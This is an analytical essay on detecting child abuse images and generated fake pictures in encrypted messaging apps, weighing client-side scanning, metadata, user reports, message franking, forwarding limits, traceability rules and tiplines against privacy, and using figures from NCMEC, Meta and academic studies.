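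Human review works well against pictures that match by mistake, but not against real abuse images that somebody sends to an enemy, because reviewers would correctly confirm them. The German cases of hijacked social media accounts show that this is a practical problem. Automatic reporting could make such attacks easier on a large scale. A scanner that blocks images without reporting them would not help the attacker, and it would protect the target if it also checked incoming pictures.

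Levy and Robinson also report that in 2021 the UK's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and referred 20,038 of them to local police. Some of the rest were incomplete and some turned out not to show abuse, so the share not referred is not an error rate. But the figures suggest that a report often does not lead to a case, even after reviewers have seen it.

### Moving to another app

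Neither side disputes that offenders can evade both matching and classifiers. Abelson and colleagues argue that motivated offenders would also switch to an app that doesn't scan, while most people would stay where their friends are. In that case, a scanner in one app would reduce the privacy of the people who stayed, but not of the offenders it was meant to catch.

The Canadian Centre calls this fatalism and compares it to opposing gun laws because criminals can find other sources. It argues that obstacles reduce crime even when some people get around them. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a survey of more than 30,000 offenders by Protect Children Finland, in which many said they chose encrypted apps because they thought the risk of exposure or prosecution was lower. *Just in Plain Sight* (2025) likewise reports that people who exchange abuse images tend to choose the most private networks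 they can.

The foundation presents the survey as a reason to act on encrypted apps, but the survey is also the best evidence for the critics' argument. People who chose an app because it isn't monitored would probably leave once it was. Scanning in the operating system would be harder to avoid, but a flaw in the scanner or a change in its purpose would also do the most damage there.

But many people who share abuse images are not careful offenders. Levy and Robinson say that much of the material in NCMEC's reports seems to come from people who share a shocking picture in disgust or as a misjudged joke. These people have no reason to change apps, and a block would stop them from spreading a picture that a victim wants gone. The same applies to a boy who wants to share a fake nude with his classmates, since he has to use the app they use.

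Anderson doubts that reports from scanning matter as much as governments claim. He estimates that they lead to roughly 750 British prosecutions a year, under 3% of the 27,233 prosecutions for indecent images in 2019. This estimate leaves out other outcomes, such as the more than 8,000 children British authorities recorded as "safeguarded" in 2021, a term Anderson thinks is too elastic to mean much. Levy and Robinson say that individual reports can't be linked to convictions using existing data, which is an odd gap given how much governments rely on these reports in the debate.

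### The comparison with malware checks

The Internet Watch Foundation's best-known argument is that encrypted apps already fetch link previews, warn about suspicious links and block known malware, so they could block known abuse images too.

Link previews don't help the argument much. They show that an app can process content before encrypting it, which nobody disputes, but they don't check that content against a list. WhatsApp's warning is also quite basic. According to the *Briefing on the fundamental differences between spam/malware filters and CSA detection* (2025) by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, the app looks for characters that don't normally appear in genuine web addresses, without any information entering or leaving the phone. The malware check is a much closer match, so it is worth asking who controls it and whom it serves.

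| | Malware check | Upload prevention | Scanning that reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it runs | The developer or the user | Parliament, if the foundation succeeds | The company or a legislature |
| Who learns of a match | The user | The user | The company and perhaps the police |
| Whom it protects | The user and the people they message | The child in the picture, and recipients | The same people, and any children the police find |
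| Who can inspect the list | Often anyone | Only authorised people | Only authorised people |

Abelson and colleagues say that client-side scanning, unlike antivirus software, works against the user instead of protecting them. Levy and Robinson disagree, arguing that scanning would also protect people from receiving abuse images and could warn children before they send pictures of themselves. They add that antivirus and anti-fraud programs sometimes incriminate the device's owner. They have a point, since a malware check on outgoing files protects the recipient more than the sender. But people can usually choose and remove their antivirus program, and a scanner that users could switch off would do little to stop offenders.

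EDRi's comparison addressed EU proposals that included reports to the authorities, so many of its objections don't apply to upload prevention, which notifies only the sender. Three differences remain: the law would require the check, users couldn't override a mistake, and the list would be secret.

Abelson and colleagues offer a better comparison in the software that stops scanners and copiers from copying banknotes, which they cite as a control with a properly limited purpose. Copier owners didn't ask for this software and it doesn't serve them, but hardly anybody minds. Anyone can check what a copier refuses to copy, because everybody knows what banknotes look like, but nobody can lawfully test a scanner for abuse images in the same way. The case for a blocking scanner therefore depends mostly on whether people can trust those who keep and audit the list of images to block.

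### Warning, blocking and reporting

The costs differ a great deal depending on what the phone looks for and what it does when it finds something.

| Design | Innocent pictures that strangers see | How a government could misuse it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about new images | None | Hardly at all, since users can ignore it | Helps people who want help |
| Block known images | None | To censor particular pictures | Stops copies |
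| Block new images | None | To censor a whole kind of picture | Stops some new abuse images, and some lawful pictures |
| Report known images | Few | To find people who send particular pictures | Identifies some offenders |
| Report new images | Very many | To find people by the kind of picture they send | May lead police to a child who is still being abused |

A scanner that blocks images would be fairly difficult to misuse secretly. If phones began refusing to send a protest photograph, thousands of people would notice, and unlike someone with an abuse image, they could lawfully show the picture to a journalist. A scanner that reports images could search for the same photograph without users knowing.

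The Global Encryption Coalition, whose steering committee includes the Internet Society and Mozilla, rejects these distinctions. It argues that "scanning is still scanning", whether the images are known or unknown, and that checking images at the point of upload defeats end-to-end encryption. The coalition is roughly right about security, because every version needs new code and a way to update it. It is wrong about privacy, because blocking known images exposes nobody's pictures, while reporting new images could expose millions.

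Some defenders of encryption are less strict. Alec Muffett, a security engineer who writes in defence of end-to-end encryption, points out that an app can try to keep its user safe without doing client-side scanning, and notes that Meta's nudity filter for teenagers doesn't report to anyone. Anderson accepts that a user-controlled alarm on the phone might well be lawful.

The critics' best argument against a blocking scanner is that one software update could make it report matches. In principle, the maker of any messaging app could also release an update that copies every message. But ordering a company to adjust an existing scanner is easier than ordering it to build one. Abelson and colleagues say that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws in 2021 that could force companies to retarget existing scanning tools. A law that required blocking could also forbid reporting, though a later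 parliament could repeal that ban.

Child Safety in Europe's *Balancing Cybersecurity, Privacy and Child Protection in detecting Child Sexual Abuse*, an advocacy paper in favour of detection, accepts that designs which only block or warn protect privacy better but make it harder to prosecute offenders and find victims. It also suggests running detection only on children's devices, perhaps with limited blocking on adults' phones.

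### What local generation changes

A scan for known images can stop only part of the abuse material that people send. The share it blocks is

$$\text{share blocked}=\ell\times m\times u$$

where $\ell$ is the share of abusive pictures that are on the list, $m$ is the share of those that the software recognises, and $u$ is the share that people send through apps that scan. Suppose $m$ is 95% and $u$ is 70%. If 80% of the pictures are on the list, the scan blocks about 53% of them. If only 20% are on the list, it blocks about 13%. Nobody has measured these shares in encrypted chats, but local generation pushes $\ell$ down, because each new picture starts off the list.

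Client-side scanning needs code on every phone, a trusted list of known images and auditors, however few images it stops. Scanning for known images would still help people whose photographs have circulated for years, but it would miss most generated images. Governments that adopted it because of generated images would soon notice this and have a strong reason to extend it to new images.

That extension would weaken security and privacy much more than adding entries to a list. Auditors can at least look at each picture behind a list. A classifier consists of parameters, so auditors can test it on examples but can't establish everything it would flag. Publishing a fingerprint would let people check that every phone had the same classifier, but not what else its makers had trained it to find.

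A classifier would also make it harder to keep people's pictures on their phones. Researchers have repeatedly extracted sensitive training examples from machine-learning models, and this classifier would have been trained on pictures of abused children. Abelson and colleagues conclude that large parts of such a model would have to stay on a server. Levy and Robinson suggest that phones could refer some pictures to larger models on servers, because phones have limited computing power. Under either arrangement, some private pictures, or data about them, would probably leave the phone before anybody had established that they were illegal.

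Blocking nudity on children's phones avoids most of this. The classifier can be trained without abuse images, nothing has to leave the phone, and it can detect a picture generated a minute ago. The block would cover the phones of many boys who make fake nudes of their classmates, as well as the girls' phones. But somebody has to establish which phones belong to children, and Levy and Robinson expect this to be difficult because children have reasons to lie about their age. It would also do nothing for a woman whose adult colleagues are passing around a fake nude of her.

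## Metadata, user reports and tracing a message to its source

If a woman's colleagues pass around a fake nude of her on WhatsApp, nothing on their phones will stop them, and the company can't see the picture. But WhatsApp knows which phone numbers are in the group, and any member can send it the picture by reporting the chat. In *Outside Looking In*, Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) reviewed ways of moderating encrypted services for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, and concluded that metadata analysis and user reports were the methods most likely to preserve users' privacy and security.

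### What the company still holds

WhatsApp's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which took effect in July for users in Europe, lists information that WhatsApp has about each account, including the phone number, the profile name and, if the user uploads it, the phone's address book. WhatsApp also records which groups the account belongs to, when people created or changed those groups, and whom the user has blocked. It collects the times when the user sends and receives messages, along with the phone's model, IP address and battery level.

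WhatsApp can also see profile pictures, which the app doesn't encrypt end to end, as well as group names and pictures. People post invitation links to some groups on public websites, so outsiders can find those groups.

WhatsApp stores sent pictures in encrypted form for up to 30 days, partly so that recipients can forward them efficiently. In principle, the company could count how often phones download the same encrypted file without knowing what it shows, though its policy doesn't describe such a count.

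WhatsApp's statement that it keeps no logs of who messages whom can be consistent with all this, since a record of when someone sent messages need not include the recipients. But the company can start recording recipients. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* reports that, according to a spokesperson, WhatsApp responds to orders requiring it to provide, in real time, the names of the people a specific person is messaging.

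Signal deliberately gathers much less. When an American grand jury demanded records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected.

| | WhatsApp | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Holds it | Holds it |
| Address book | Holds contact information if the user uploads it | Checks which contacts use Signal without keeping the list |
| Group members | Can see them | Stores an encrypted list that it can't read |
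| Group names and pictures | Can see them | Can't see them |
| Times of messages | Collects them | Keeps only the date of the last connection |

Signal can't ban a group for its name or picture, and a court can't make it hand over a list of the members.

### Finding accounts by their behaviour

WhatsApp looks for accounts that behave like those it has already banned. Kamara and colleagues describe how a company can train a model on banned accounts' registration details, messaging rates and complaint counts, then score other accounts for similarity. Spam is the easiest to detect, because few people send a thousand messages a minute.

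For child abuse material, the unencrypted pictures matter more. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explained that the company scans profile photos for it. An outside firm now receives some profile and group pictures and helps WhatsApp decide which its reviewers should see first. In effect, WhatsApp can use hash lists and classifiers on a group's picture but not on the messages inside the group.

In 2021 WhatsApp said these methods led it to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of child abuse material. Its current privacy statement says it bans groups for this, but gives no number. The larger totals WhatsApp publishes are for all kinds of abuse. Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* (2026) reports that WhatsApp banned 5,470,958 Indian accounts in April 2026, many of them before any user complained.

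These figures don't measure the share of abusers that WhatsApp finds. In 2018 Israeli charities found groups of up to 256 members that advertised themselves with explicit pictures or names, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp's Child Porn Problem*. WhatsApp's automated checks had missed many of them, and several were still active weeks after the charities told Facebook. The checks have presumably improved since, but those groups were easy to detect. The same software would find nothing suspicious in a group called "Sunday football" with a picture of a ball.

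Banning an account helps the police much less than reporting a picture does. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" when it has enough information for the police to act on, usually user details, the images and a possible location. Metadata can supply the user details and a rough location, but not the images. A banned person may return with a new phone number, and WhatsApp may have no evidence to give an investigator except that the account looked suspicious.

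Such suspicion can cover a large share of accounts. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta has far more information, including what people search for and whether teenagers block them. In a letter to the American senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) wrote that in 2025 it had used these signals to identify more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts that had shown potentially suspicious behaviour. That is about one account for every nine of its 3.5 billion users. Meta stopped these accounts from interacting with teenagers and automatically removed over 4 million of them, according to its *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026).

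Meta's response seems about right for evidence this weak, since it does little harm if Instagram stops recommending teenagers' accounts to a harmless adult. It would be absurd to send 400 million names to the police on the same evidence.

### What a user report sends

Anyone who receives a picture can show it to someone else, and a report button makes this easy. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, a report sends the company the last five messages from the reported person or group, along with the account or group's ID, the time of the message and whether it was text, an image or a video. WhatsApp doesn't tell the reported person. On Messenger, Meta reviews up to 30 recent messages, according to its *Report a message or conversation on Messenger*.

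User reporting leaves the encryption intact, because the recipient already has the messages and chooses to share them. It also makes software's flags on new images much more reliable, because reported pictures are far more likely to be abusive than pictures in general. If one reported picture in 20 showed child abuse, the classifier that catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent pictures would be right in about 98% of its flags, compared with one in 1,100 when it searched everybody's pictures.

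User reports fail when nobody in the chat wants to complain, as in a closed group whose members trade abuse images. In a class group where boys share a fake nude, a friend of the girl may be willing to report it, but reporting a group on WhatsApp removes her from it, so she can't see what the boys post next. The report also contains only the last five messages, and in a busy group a picture sent an hour earlier may not be among them.

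Figures from services that can read what people post suggest how much detection depends on automatic searching. Between October and December 2025, Meta removed 13 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content from Facebook and Instagram, and found over 96% of them before anyone reported them. People would probably have reported more if the software had not found them first. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 170,000 came from the public, including around 5,700 directly from victims.

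### Proving what somebody sent

A moderator who receives a report has to know that it is genuine, because somebody with a modified app could invent an abusive message and claim that another user had sent it. The service cannot read the original messages, so it has nothing to compare with the report.

Message franking solves this problem. Facebook introduced it in 2016 for Secret Conversations, Messenger's earlier, optional encrypted chats. It works a little like a postmark on a sealed envelope. It uses a function $F$ that turns a secret key and some data into a short tag. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key, and in a sound design nobody can find two messages that have the same tag.

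First, the sender's phone picks a new random key, $k$, and computes a tag for the message, $m$:

$$t=F(k,m)$$

It puts $k$ inside the encrypted message, next to $m$, and attaches $t$ to the outside. The service can see $t$ but learns nothing about the message from it.

The service then adds a stamp of its own, using a secret key, $K$, that never leaves its servers:

$$s=F(K;\;t,\text{sender},\text{recipient},\text{time})$$

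The platform delivers the encrypted message with $t$ and $s$ attached, and doesn't need to keep a copy of any of them. The recipient's phone decrypts the message, finds $k$, and checks that $F(k,m)$ equals $t$. If they differ, the app rejects the message, so a sender can't avoid being reported by attaching a false tag.

To report the message, the recipient's phone sends the service the message $m$, its key $k$, the tag $t$ and the service's stamp $s$, along with the sender, recipient and time. The service then recomputes $t$ and $s$. If $s$ matches, the service carried $t$ between those two people at that time, and if $t$ also matches, $m$ is the message that went with it. The recipient can't frame anyone, because forging a stamp would require the service's key $K$. The rest of the conversation stays private because every other message has its own random key.

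When someone sends a picture, the message typically contains a key and a fingerprint for an encrypted file stored on the server, and reporting the message reveals the key to that one file. In 2018 cryptographers found that a sender could make a picture that a recipient would see but couldn't properly report, and Facebook fixed the flaw. Other researchers have designed versions of this reporting system that let people reveal only part of a message, or that work on services where the sender's identity is hidden from the company.

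A drawback of franking is that it removes deniability. In the protocol Signal and WhatsApp use, a recipient can be sure who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else. The protocol's designers regarded this as a protection. A dissident, for example, might not want a former friend to hold proof of what she wrote. In 2021, Kamara and colleagues named WhatsApp and Signal as services without franking. But a franked report can also protect the person who makes it, by showing that they received an illegal picture and did not originate it.

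Franking gives good proof of who sent a generated image to whom. If a resident reports a fake photograph of the mayor in handcuffs, the messaging company can be sure which account posted it in the residents' group. It can't tell whether that person made the picture or received it from someone else.

### Slowing a message down

A service can make forwarding harder without knowing what people forward. WhatsApp's app counts how many times a message has been forwarded and labels those forwarded many times. This happens on the phone, so the company doesn't need to read the message. Since 2019, users have been limited to forwarding a message to five chats at once, and since 2020, they have been limited to one chat at a time for messages already forwarded many times.

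*How can we combat online misinformation?* (Johansson, Enock and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways platforms slow the spread of false stories, such as ranking them lower in feeds or hiding them from searches. Encrypted chats have no feed to rank, so limiting forwarding is one of the few ways to slow false stories there.

It doesn't need to stop everyone in order to work. Suppose each chat that receives a picture leads on average to $R$ further chats. If $R$ is above 1, the picture keeps spreading until people lose interest. If $R$ is below 1, it dies out after reaching an average of

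$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

chats, counting the first. If a limit cut $R$ from 1.2 to 0.6, a picture that might have reached thousands of chats would reach between two and three.

WhatsApp said that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% in the weeks after it introduced the one-chat limit in April 2020. This is the company's own figure from the first weeks of the pandemic, with no comparison group, and it covers messages of every kind. In 2019 Philipe Melo, Kiran Garimella and colleagues simulated the earlier limits on networks of public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulations, the limits considerably delayed the spread of messages but did not stop the most viral ones. A delay still helps if fact-checkers use the time to publish a correction.

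Forwarding limits restrict true messages as well as false ones, since a message may be popular simply because it is interesting, as Kamara and colleagues point out. The limits also do nothing about pictures that harm someone without spreading widely. For example, a fake nude that a boy posts in a group of 30 classmates does most of its damage before anyone forwards it.

### Tracing a message to its first sender

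Governments often want to know who first sent a message, which franking doesn't reveal. In 2019 the cryptographer Nirvan Tyagi and colleagues published a way to extend franking to a chain of forwarded messages. The service stores a small encrypted record for each message, and the key to that record travels inside the encrypted message. When someone forwards the message, the new record also contains the key to the previous one.

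The company can't open any of these records until a recipient reports a message and hands over its key. The company then opens that message's record, which contains the key to the previous one, and repeats this until it reaches the first message. A fuller version also follows each branch of forwards to find everyone who received the message.

The weakness of tracing is that one person's report exposes many others. If A sends a picture to B, and B forwards it to C, C's report reveals A to the company, although neither A nor B agreed to this. Kamara and colleagues give the example of a message that has passed through a thousand links, where a report by the last recipient would identify the 999 people who received it earlier. They conclude that franking is compatible with end-to-end encryption and tracing is not.

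Later designs reveal less. In 2021 Charlotte Peale, Saba Eskandarian and Dan Boneh published one that identifies the first sender without revealing the people in between. FACTS, a system published soon afterwards, reveals the first sender only after enough people have complained about the message. This threshold would protect someone whose joke annoyed one relative, but an organised group could still file enough complaints to identify a person it disliked.

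| Design | What triggers it | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Franking | One report | The person who sent the message to the reporter |
| Tyagi's tracing | One report | Everybody along the chain, or everyone who received the message |
| First-sender tracing | One report | The first sender |
| FACTS | A set number of complaints | The first sender |
| India's rule | A court or government order | The first sender in India |

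None of these designs can trace content back to before it entered the service. Someone who saves a picture from Facebook and sends it on WhatsApp appears in WhatsApp's records as its first sender. This matters particularly for locally generated images, where the first message may be the best evidence of who made the picture, but the maker can post it elsewhere and let a stranger bring it into the app.

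### India's rule

India has gone furthest in demanding traceability by law. Rule 4(2) of its Information Technology Rules 2021 requires messaging services with more than 5 million registered users there to be able to identify the "first originator" of a message when a court or an authorised government body orders it. Orders must concern offences that carry at least five years in prison, including threats to public order, rape and child sexual abuse material. The authorities may not issue an order if a less intrusive method would work, and the company doesn't have to hand over the contents of any message. If the message came from abroad, the first person who sent it within India counts as the originator.

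These are real limits, and a court might find a single order reasonable. But nobody knows in advance which message an order will concern, so the service has to be able to trace every message.

Kamara and colleagues describe two methods that the Indian government suggested. The first would attach the originator's encrypted identity to each message and keep it attached when people forward the message. The company or another party could then decrypt the identity. The second would store a hash of every message so that the service could look up the earliest copy of a given one.

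The hash database is the more worrying of the two because anybody with access could hash a protest leaflet and find out who sent it first, even if no recipient had reported it. To recognise cropped copies, the database would also need perceptual hashes, which reveal more about the pictures people send.

Both methods share the problem of deciding who the originator is. The first sender on WhatsApp may be a journalist who posts the fake picture of the mayor to ask whether it is real, or a woman who shows a friend the fake nude that a stranger emailed her. An investigator who treats the first sender as a lead can sort this out by asking questions, but one who assumes the first sender is the culprit will sometimes arrest the wrong person.

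WhatsApp challenged the rule in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, arguing that it would break encryption and violate people's right to privacy. The court had not ruled by April 2024, when WhatsApp's lawyer told the judges that the app would leave India if it had to break its encryption. In its current privacy statement, WhatsApp still calls traceability a bad idea and says it has resisted it. Kamara and colleagues also mention a Brazilian "fake news" bill from 2020 that would have required services to support a form of tracing and keep large amounts of data about their users.

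### What happened when Messenger encrypted

Messenger is the best test of how well metadata and user reports can replace reading messages, because Meta could read its messages one year and not the next. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports from all sources in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of that fall came from a change in counting. In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress that from March 2024 large companies could "bundle" reports of the same viral event, such as a meme shared by thousands of people. Only Meta did so. A bundle still lists every user and incident, so NCMEC could count the incidents.

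| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Reports in 2023 | 36.2 |
| Reports in 2024 | 20.5 |
| Incidents in 2024, after unpacking the bundles | 29.2 |
| Fall due to bundling | 8.7 |
| Remaining fall | 7.0 |
| Fall in Facebook's own reports, after adjustment | 6.9 |

In its letter to Grassley, Meta said that bundling reports "contributed significantly" to the drop. This is true of the headline figure, but bundling doesn't explain the remaining drop of 6.9 million, because that figure from the Internet Watch Foundation already allows for it. The Foundation's statement that reports fell by around 40% is easier to misread. The drop of 6.9 million is around 40% of Facebook's own reports in 2023, which numbered about 17.8 million, but 19% of all the reports that NCMEC received that year.

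NCMEC gives three reasons for the remaining fall. Meta stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but weren't illegal, which removed at most 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and the cloud company Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less than the year before, and NCMEC couldn't explain why. The third reason, which Souras called the most probable, was encryption on Messenger.

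Meta's own forecasts support her. Staff warned in 2023 that about 7.5 million reports a year from Messenger could disappear, according to documents from a New Mexico court case cited by IBTimes UK. That is close to what happened, although Meta didn't finish encrypting Messenger until the summer of 2024. An internal analysis from 2019 had predicted a larger drop, estimating that encryption would have cut Meta's reports for the previous year from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, according to Fine Day Radio's *Meta executives called Messenger encryption plan irresponsible in internal messages*. As Mark Zuckerberg prepared to announce the plan that year, Meta's head of content policy, Monika Bickert, wrote to a colleague that it was "so irresponsible", according to Paul and Horwitz's (2026) Reuters report, *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'*.

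Reports also fell a lot at Google and the others, without explanation and without a change like Messenger's, so some caution is needed in attributing Facebook's fall to encryption. Meta introduced encryption gradually, so monthly figures for each country would show whether reports fell as it arrived. Without those figures, it seems very likely that encryption caused most of Facebook's fall, but the exact share is uncertain.

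It is harder to tell how useful the lost reports would have been. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of these statistics, distinguishes incidents that are illegal, those that companies detect, those they report, and those that give the police something new to act on. Encryption reduced the number detected and reported, but it is unclear how much it reduced the number that police could act on. Many reports concern copies. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025, 48% were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in its files more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Some of the lost reports would have repeated thousands of earlier ones about the same video, while others might have led to a child nobody knew about.

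Meta says it still finds offenders through metadata, public signals and user reports. But neither the count of suspicious accounts in its letter nor its child abuse report totals show how many Messenger reports it recovered through metadata. Meta sent NCMEC nearly 11 million reports in 2025, according to The Record's *Senator launches inquiry into tech giants*. That total can't be compared directly with those from before encryption, because of bundling and because Meta expanded its Instagram scanning in 2025, which temporarily produced many near-duplicate reports.

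WhatsApp gives a rough idea of how much an encrypted service can report. In 2023 it sent NCMEC about 1.4 million reports, relying only on user reports and the parts of the app it can see. That is a substantial number, but WhatsApp has many more users than Messenger, and Facebook's reports alone fell by five times that number in a year.

### What metadata can't show about a picture

A company can use metadata to find a group, but not to tell whether the group's pictures came from a camera or an image model. The time, sender and recipients are the same in both cases. The app also compresses both kinds of picture in the same way, so the size of the encrypted file doesn't help.

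NCMEC's counts of generated images depend heavily on somebody seeing the file or the request. Of the 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI in 2025, more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in AI training data. Amazon's reports contained no information that could help find an offender or a victim. Of the rest, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make generated abuse material. When someone generates an image locally and sends it through an encrypted service, such counts miss both the request and the file.

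Metadata also works better for some kinds of misuse than for others. Suppose a new group has 200 members from 15 countries who share no contacts, and most joined through a link on a website that WhatsApp already distrusts. Several use phones that once belonged to banned accounts. This is a fairly strong case for a closer look, whatever the pictures show. A class group, by contrast, might have 30 members of the same age in one town who all know each other. If a boy posts a fake nude of a girl in the class, the group's metadata that afternoon looks much the same as on any other.

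### The cost of keeping contact graphs

To spot the international group, the company has to know who belongs to which groups, and preferably who knows whom. This network of connections, often called a contact graph, can be as revealing as the messages themselves. A midnight call to a newspaper, or regular contact with an abortion clinic or a divorce lawyer, suggests what the conversation was about. ProPublica reported that WhatsApp data helped American prosecutors build a case against a Treasury Department employee who had leaked confidential documents to BuzzFeed News.

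A graph also includes people who have done nothing wrong. If everybody has 150 contacts and their circles don't overlap, an investigator who starts with one suspect and goes two steps out reaches 22,500 people. Some of them may never have joined the service and appear only because friends uploaded their numbers. Others may be in a suspicious group only because a stranger added them.

A service can limit the harm to privacy by deleting records quickly or keeping detailed ones only after it has found a problem, which is roughly what WhatsApp says it does. This protects most people from searches of their past activity, but police who learn about a picture in June may be unable to find out who was sharing it in March. EU law also limits what a messaging company may do with data about who contacts whom.

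Kamara and colleagues suggest keeping the analysis on the user's phone, so that the metadata never reaches the company. This works for warning that an unknown adult is contacting a child, because the child's phone has all the information needed. It works much less well for finding a network of offenders, because no single phone has the data to show that 12 members of a group belonged to other groups that WhatsApp has already banned.

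## Tiplines and samples of group chats

Every phone in a group chat has the pictures posted there, so any member can show them to an outsider, though no single phone can map a network of offenders. Tiplines let people send the pictures to fact-checkers. Researchers also join groups that are open to anyone, or ask people to donate copies of their chats. Unlike metadata, these methods let outsiders see the picture itself, but only if someone who can already see it passes it on.

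### What happens to a forwarded picture

When someone forwards a fake photograph to a tipline, software first checks whether anyone has sent the same picture before. In the best-studied case, *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) treated two images as the same if their PDQ hashes differed at fewer than 31 positions.

Text needs a different method because people reword and translate rumours. A language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares two lists, $u$ and $v$, with

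$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Kazemi and colleagues put a message into an existing cluster if it scored at least 0.9 against a message already there, and otherwise started a new cluster.

If the organisation has already checked the item, a bot can send the resident the answer immediately. If not, a fact-checker has to decide whether to investigate. For the mayor's photograph, calling the police station would probably settle the question faster than examining the pixels. The fact-checker then publishes an article and sends it to the people who asked.

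The tipline also keeps the item, the time it arrived and an identifier for the sender. Over months this becomes a record of what people in private chats found suspicious, and when. Generated images are harder to group in this record because hashes usually can't link different versions of the mayor's arrest. A person has to notice that the claim is the same.

### What a tipline caught in 2019

Kazemi and colleagues studied Checkpoint, a tipline that the Indian organisation PROTO ran during the 2019 general election. The non-profit Meedan supplied the software and WhatsApp gave technical help. PROTO advertised the number in the press and on Facebook, and received 157,995 messages in four months. The researchers compared these with messages sent over the same period in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics.

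| | Images | Text messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the tipline | 48,978 | 88,662 |
| Sent to the tipline, not counting repeats | 34,655 | 37,823 |
| Share of items posted over 100 times in the public groups that also reached the tipline | 67% | 23% |
| Share of posts in the public groups that came after the item reached the tipline | 38.9% | 32% |

The tipline caught two thirds of the most popular images in the public groups, even though it received only about a tenth as many messages. It also did better than ordinary fact-checking. Only 12 of 119 popular text claims in the groups matched anything Indian fact-checkers had published or any tweet they had checked.

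About half of the images that appeared in both the tipline and the public groups reached the groups first. Among the most-shared tenth of images, though, around 80% reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that these images had circulated among individuals and small groups before they appeared in large ones. That is plausible, but some of the lead is probably an artefact of sampling. Anyone in India could write to the tipline, while the researchers saw only a sample of groups, so an image could have circulated for days in other public groups before it appeared in theirs.

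The 80% also leaves out popular images that never reached the tipline. If about two thirds of the most popular images reached it, and 80% of those arrived early, then the tipline received roughly half of the most popular images early. This is still useful, particularly for building a list of debunked images for phones to match.

Three quarters of the image clusters from the tipline matched nothing in the sampled public groups. These unmatched images are the best evidence that a tipline reaches chats researchers can't join, although some must have come from public groups outside the sample.

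The three images that people sent most often were all false, but none needed an image generator. One was a genuine old government circular about a terrorist plot, passed off as new. Another supposedly showed Pakistani flags at a political rally, and the third consisted of doctored screenshots of a television programme. People also sent the tipline versions of one text rumour 1,000 times. It claimed that three blue ticks on a WhatsApp message meant the government had seen it.

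The study shows that a tipline can find popular material, but not that the tipline corrected anybody, because the researchers had no data on the fact-checkers' answers. One of the researchers, Scott Hale, is director of research at Meedan, which has an interest in tiplines looking useful. This is a minor worry because the comparison with public groups is straightforward, but a replication by somebody outside Meedan would help.

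### How long an answer takes

Six fact-checking organisations ran tiplines in 2021 while four Indian states and one union territory held elections during the worst wave of COVID-19. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) studied 580 text messages that 451 people sent to the tiplines in English, Hindi or Telugu. The study excluded images, so it is useful mainly for its timings.

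Fact-checkers took 2.92 days on average to publish an answer to a new claim, and answered about 94% within four days. In the 2019 data, half of all submissions of a given text claim arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. If the 2021 claims spread at a similar speed, most people who asked about a new claim did so before fact-checkers had published an answer.

About two thirds of the messages never got a verdict, because they were out of scope or too vague to check. People asked for the capital of India, reported problems with a bank and sent reminders about earlier questions. Of the rest, fact-checkers rated 105 false, 33 partly false and 58 true.

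Nobody in the data had claims checked by more than one organisation, so each tipline seems to have its own audience. Data from a single tipline covers the people who follow one fact-checker, and combining several tiplines would give a better picture. Doing so depends on fact-checkers staying in business. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, describes an industry under strain since Meta announced in early 2025 that it was ending its paid fact-checking programme.

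### Joining public groups

Researchers can join public groups through invitation links instead of waiting for tips, as in the study of debunked images in Brazil and India. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) joined more than 5,000 Indian political groups this way and collected over 5 million messages, including 1.6 million images, from 250,000 people between October 2018 and June 2019.

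Three journalists labelled 2,500 of the images. Garimella and Eckles chose 500 at random and took the 2,000 that people had shared most, so popular images were heavily over-represented. To correct for this, they gave each image a weight that depended on its chance of selection. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i s_i/\pi_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if image $i$ is misinformation and 0 if it isn't, $s_i$ is the number of times people shared it, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of entering the sample. An image with a chance of one in 3,000 stands in for 3,000 images, while one that was certain to be chosen stands only for itself.

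About 13% of image shares were misinformation. The journalists recognised roughly 10% as obviously false, and fact-checkers had already debunked the other 3%. The journalists couldn't quickly classify another 42%. If those images were false as often as the ones they could classify, the total would be nearly a quarter, so 13% is closer to a minimum for these groups than a best estimate.

It also can't be applied to WhatsApp as a whole. Almost a quarter of the groups supported the governing BJP or were religious groups loosely aligned with it, while only 5% supported Congress, the main opposition party. Nobody has a complete list of groups to compare this with, so the imbalance could reflect the parties' real use of WhatsApp or how the researchers searched for groups.

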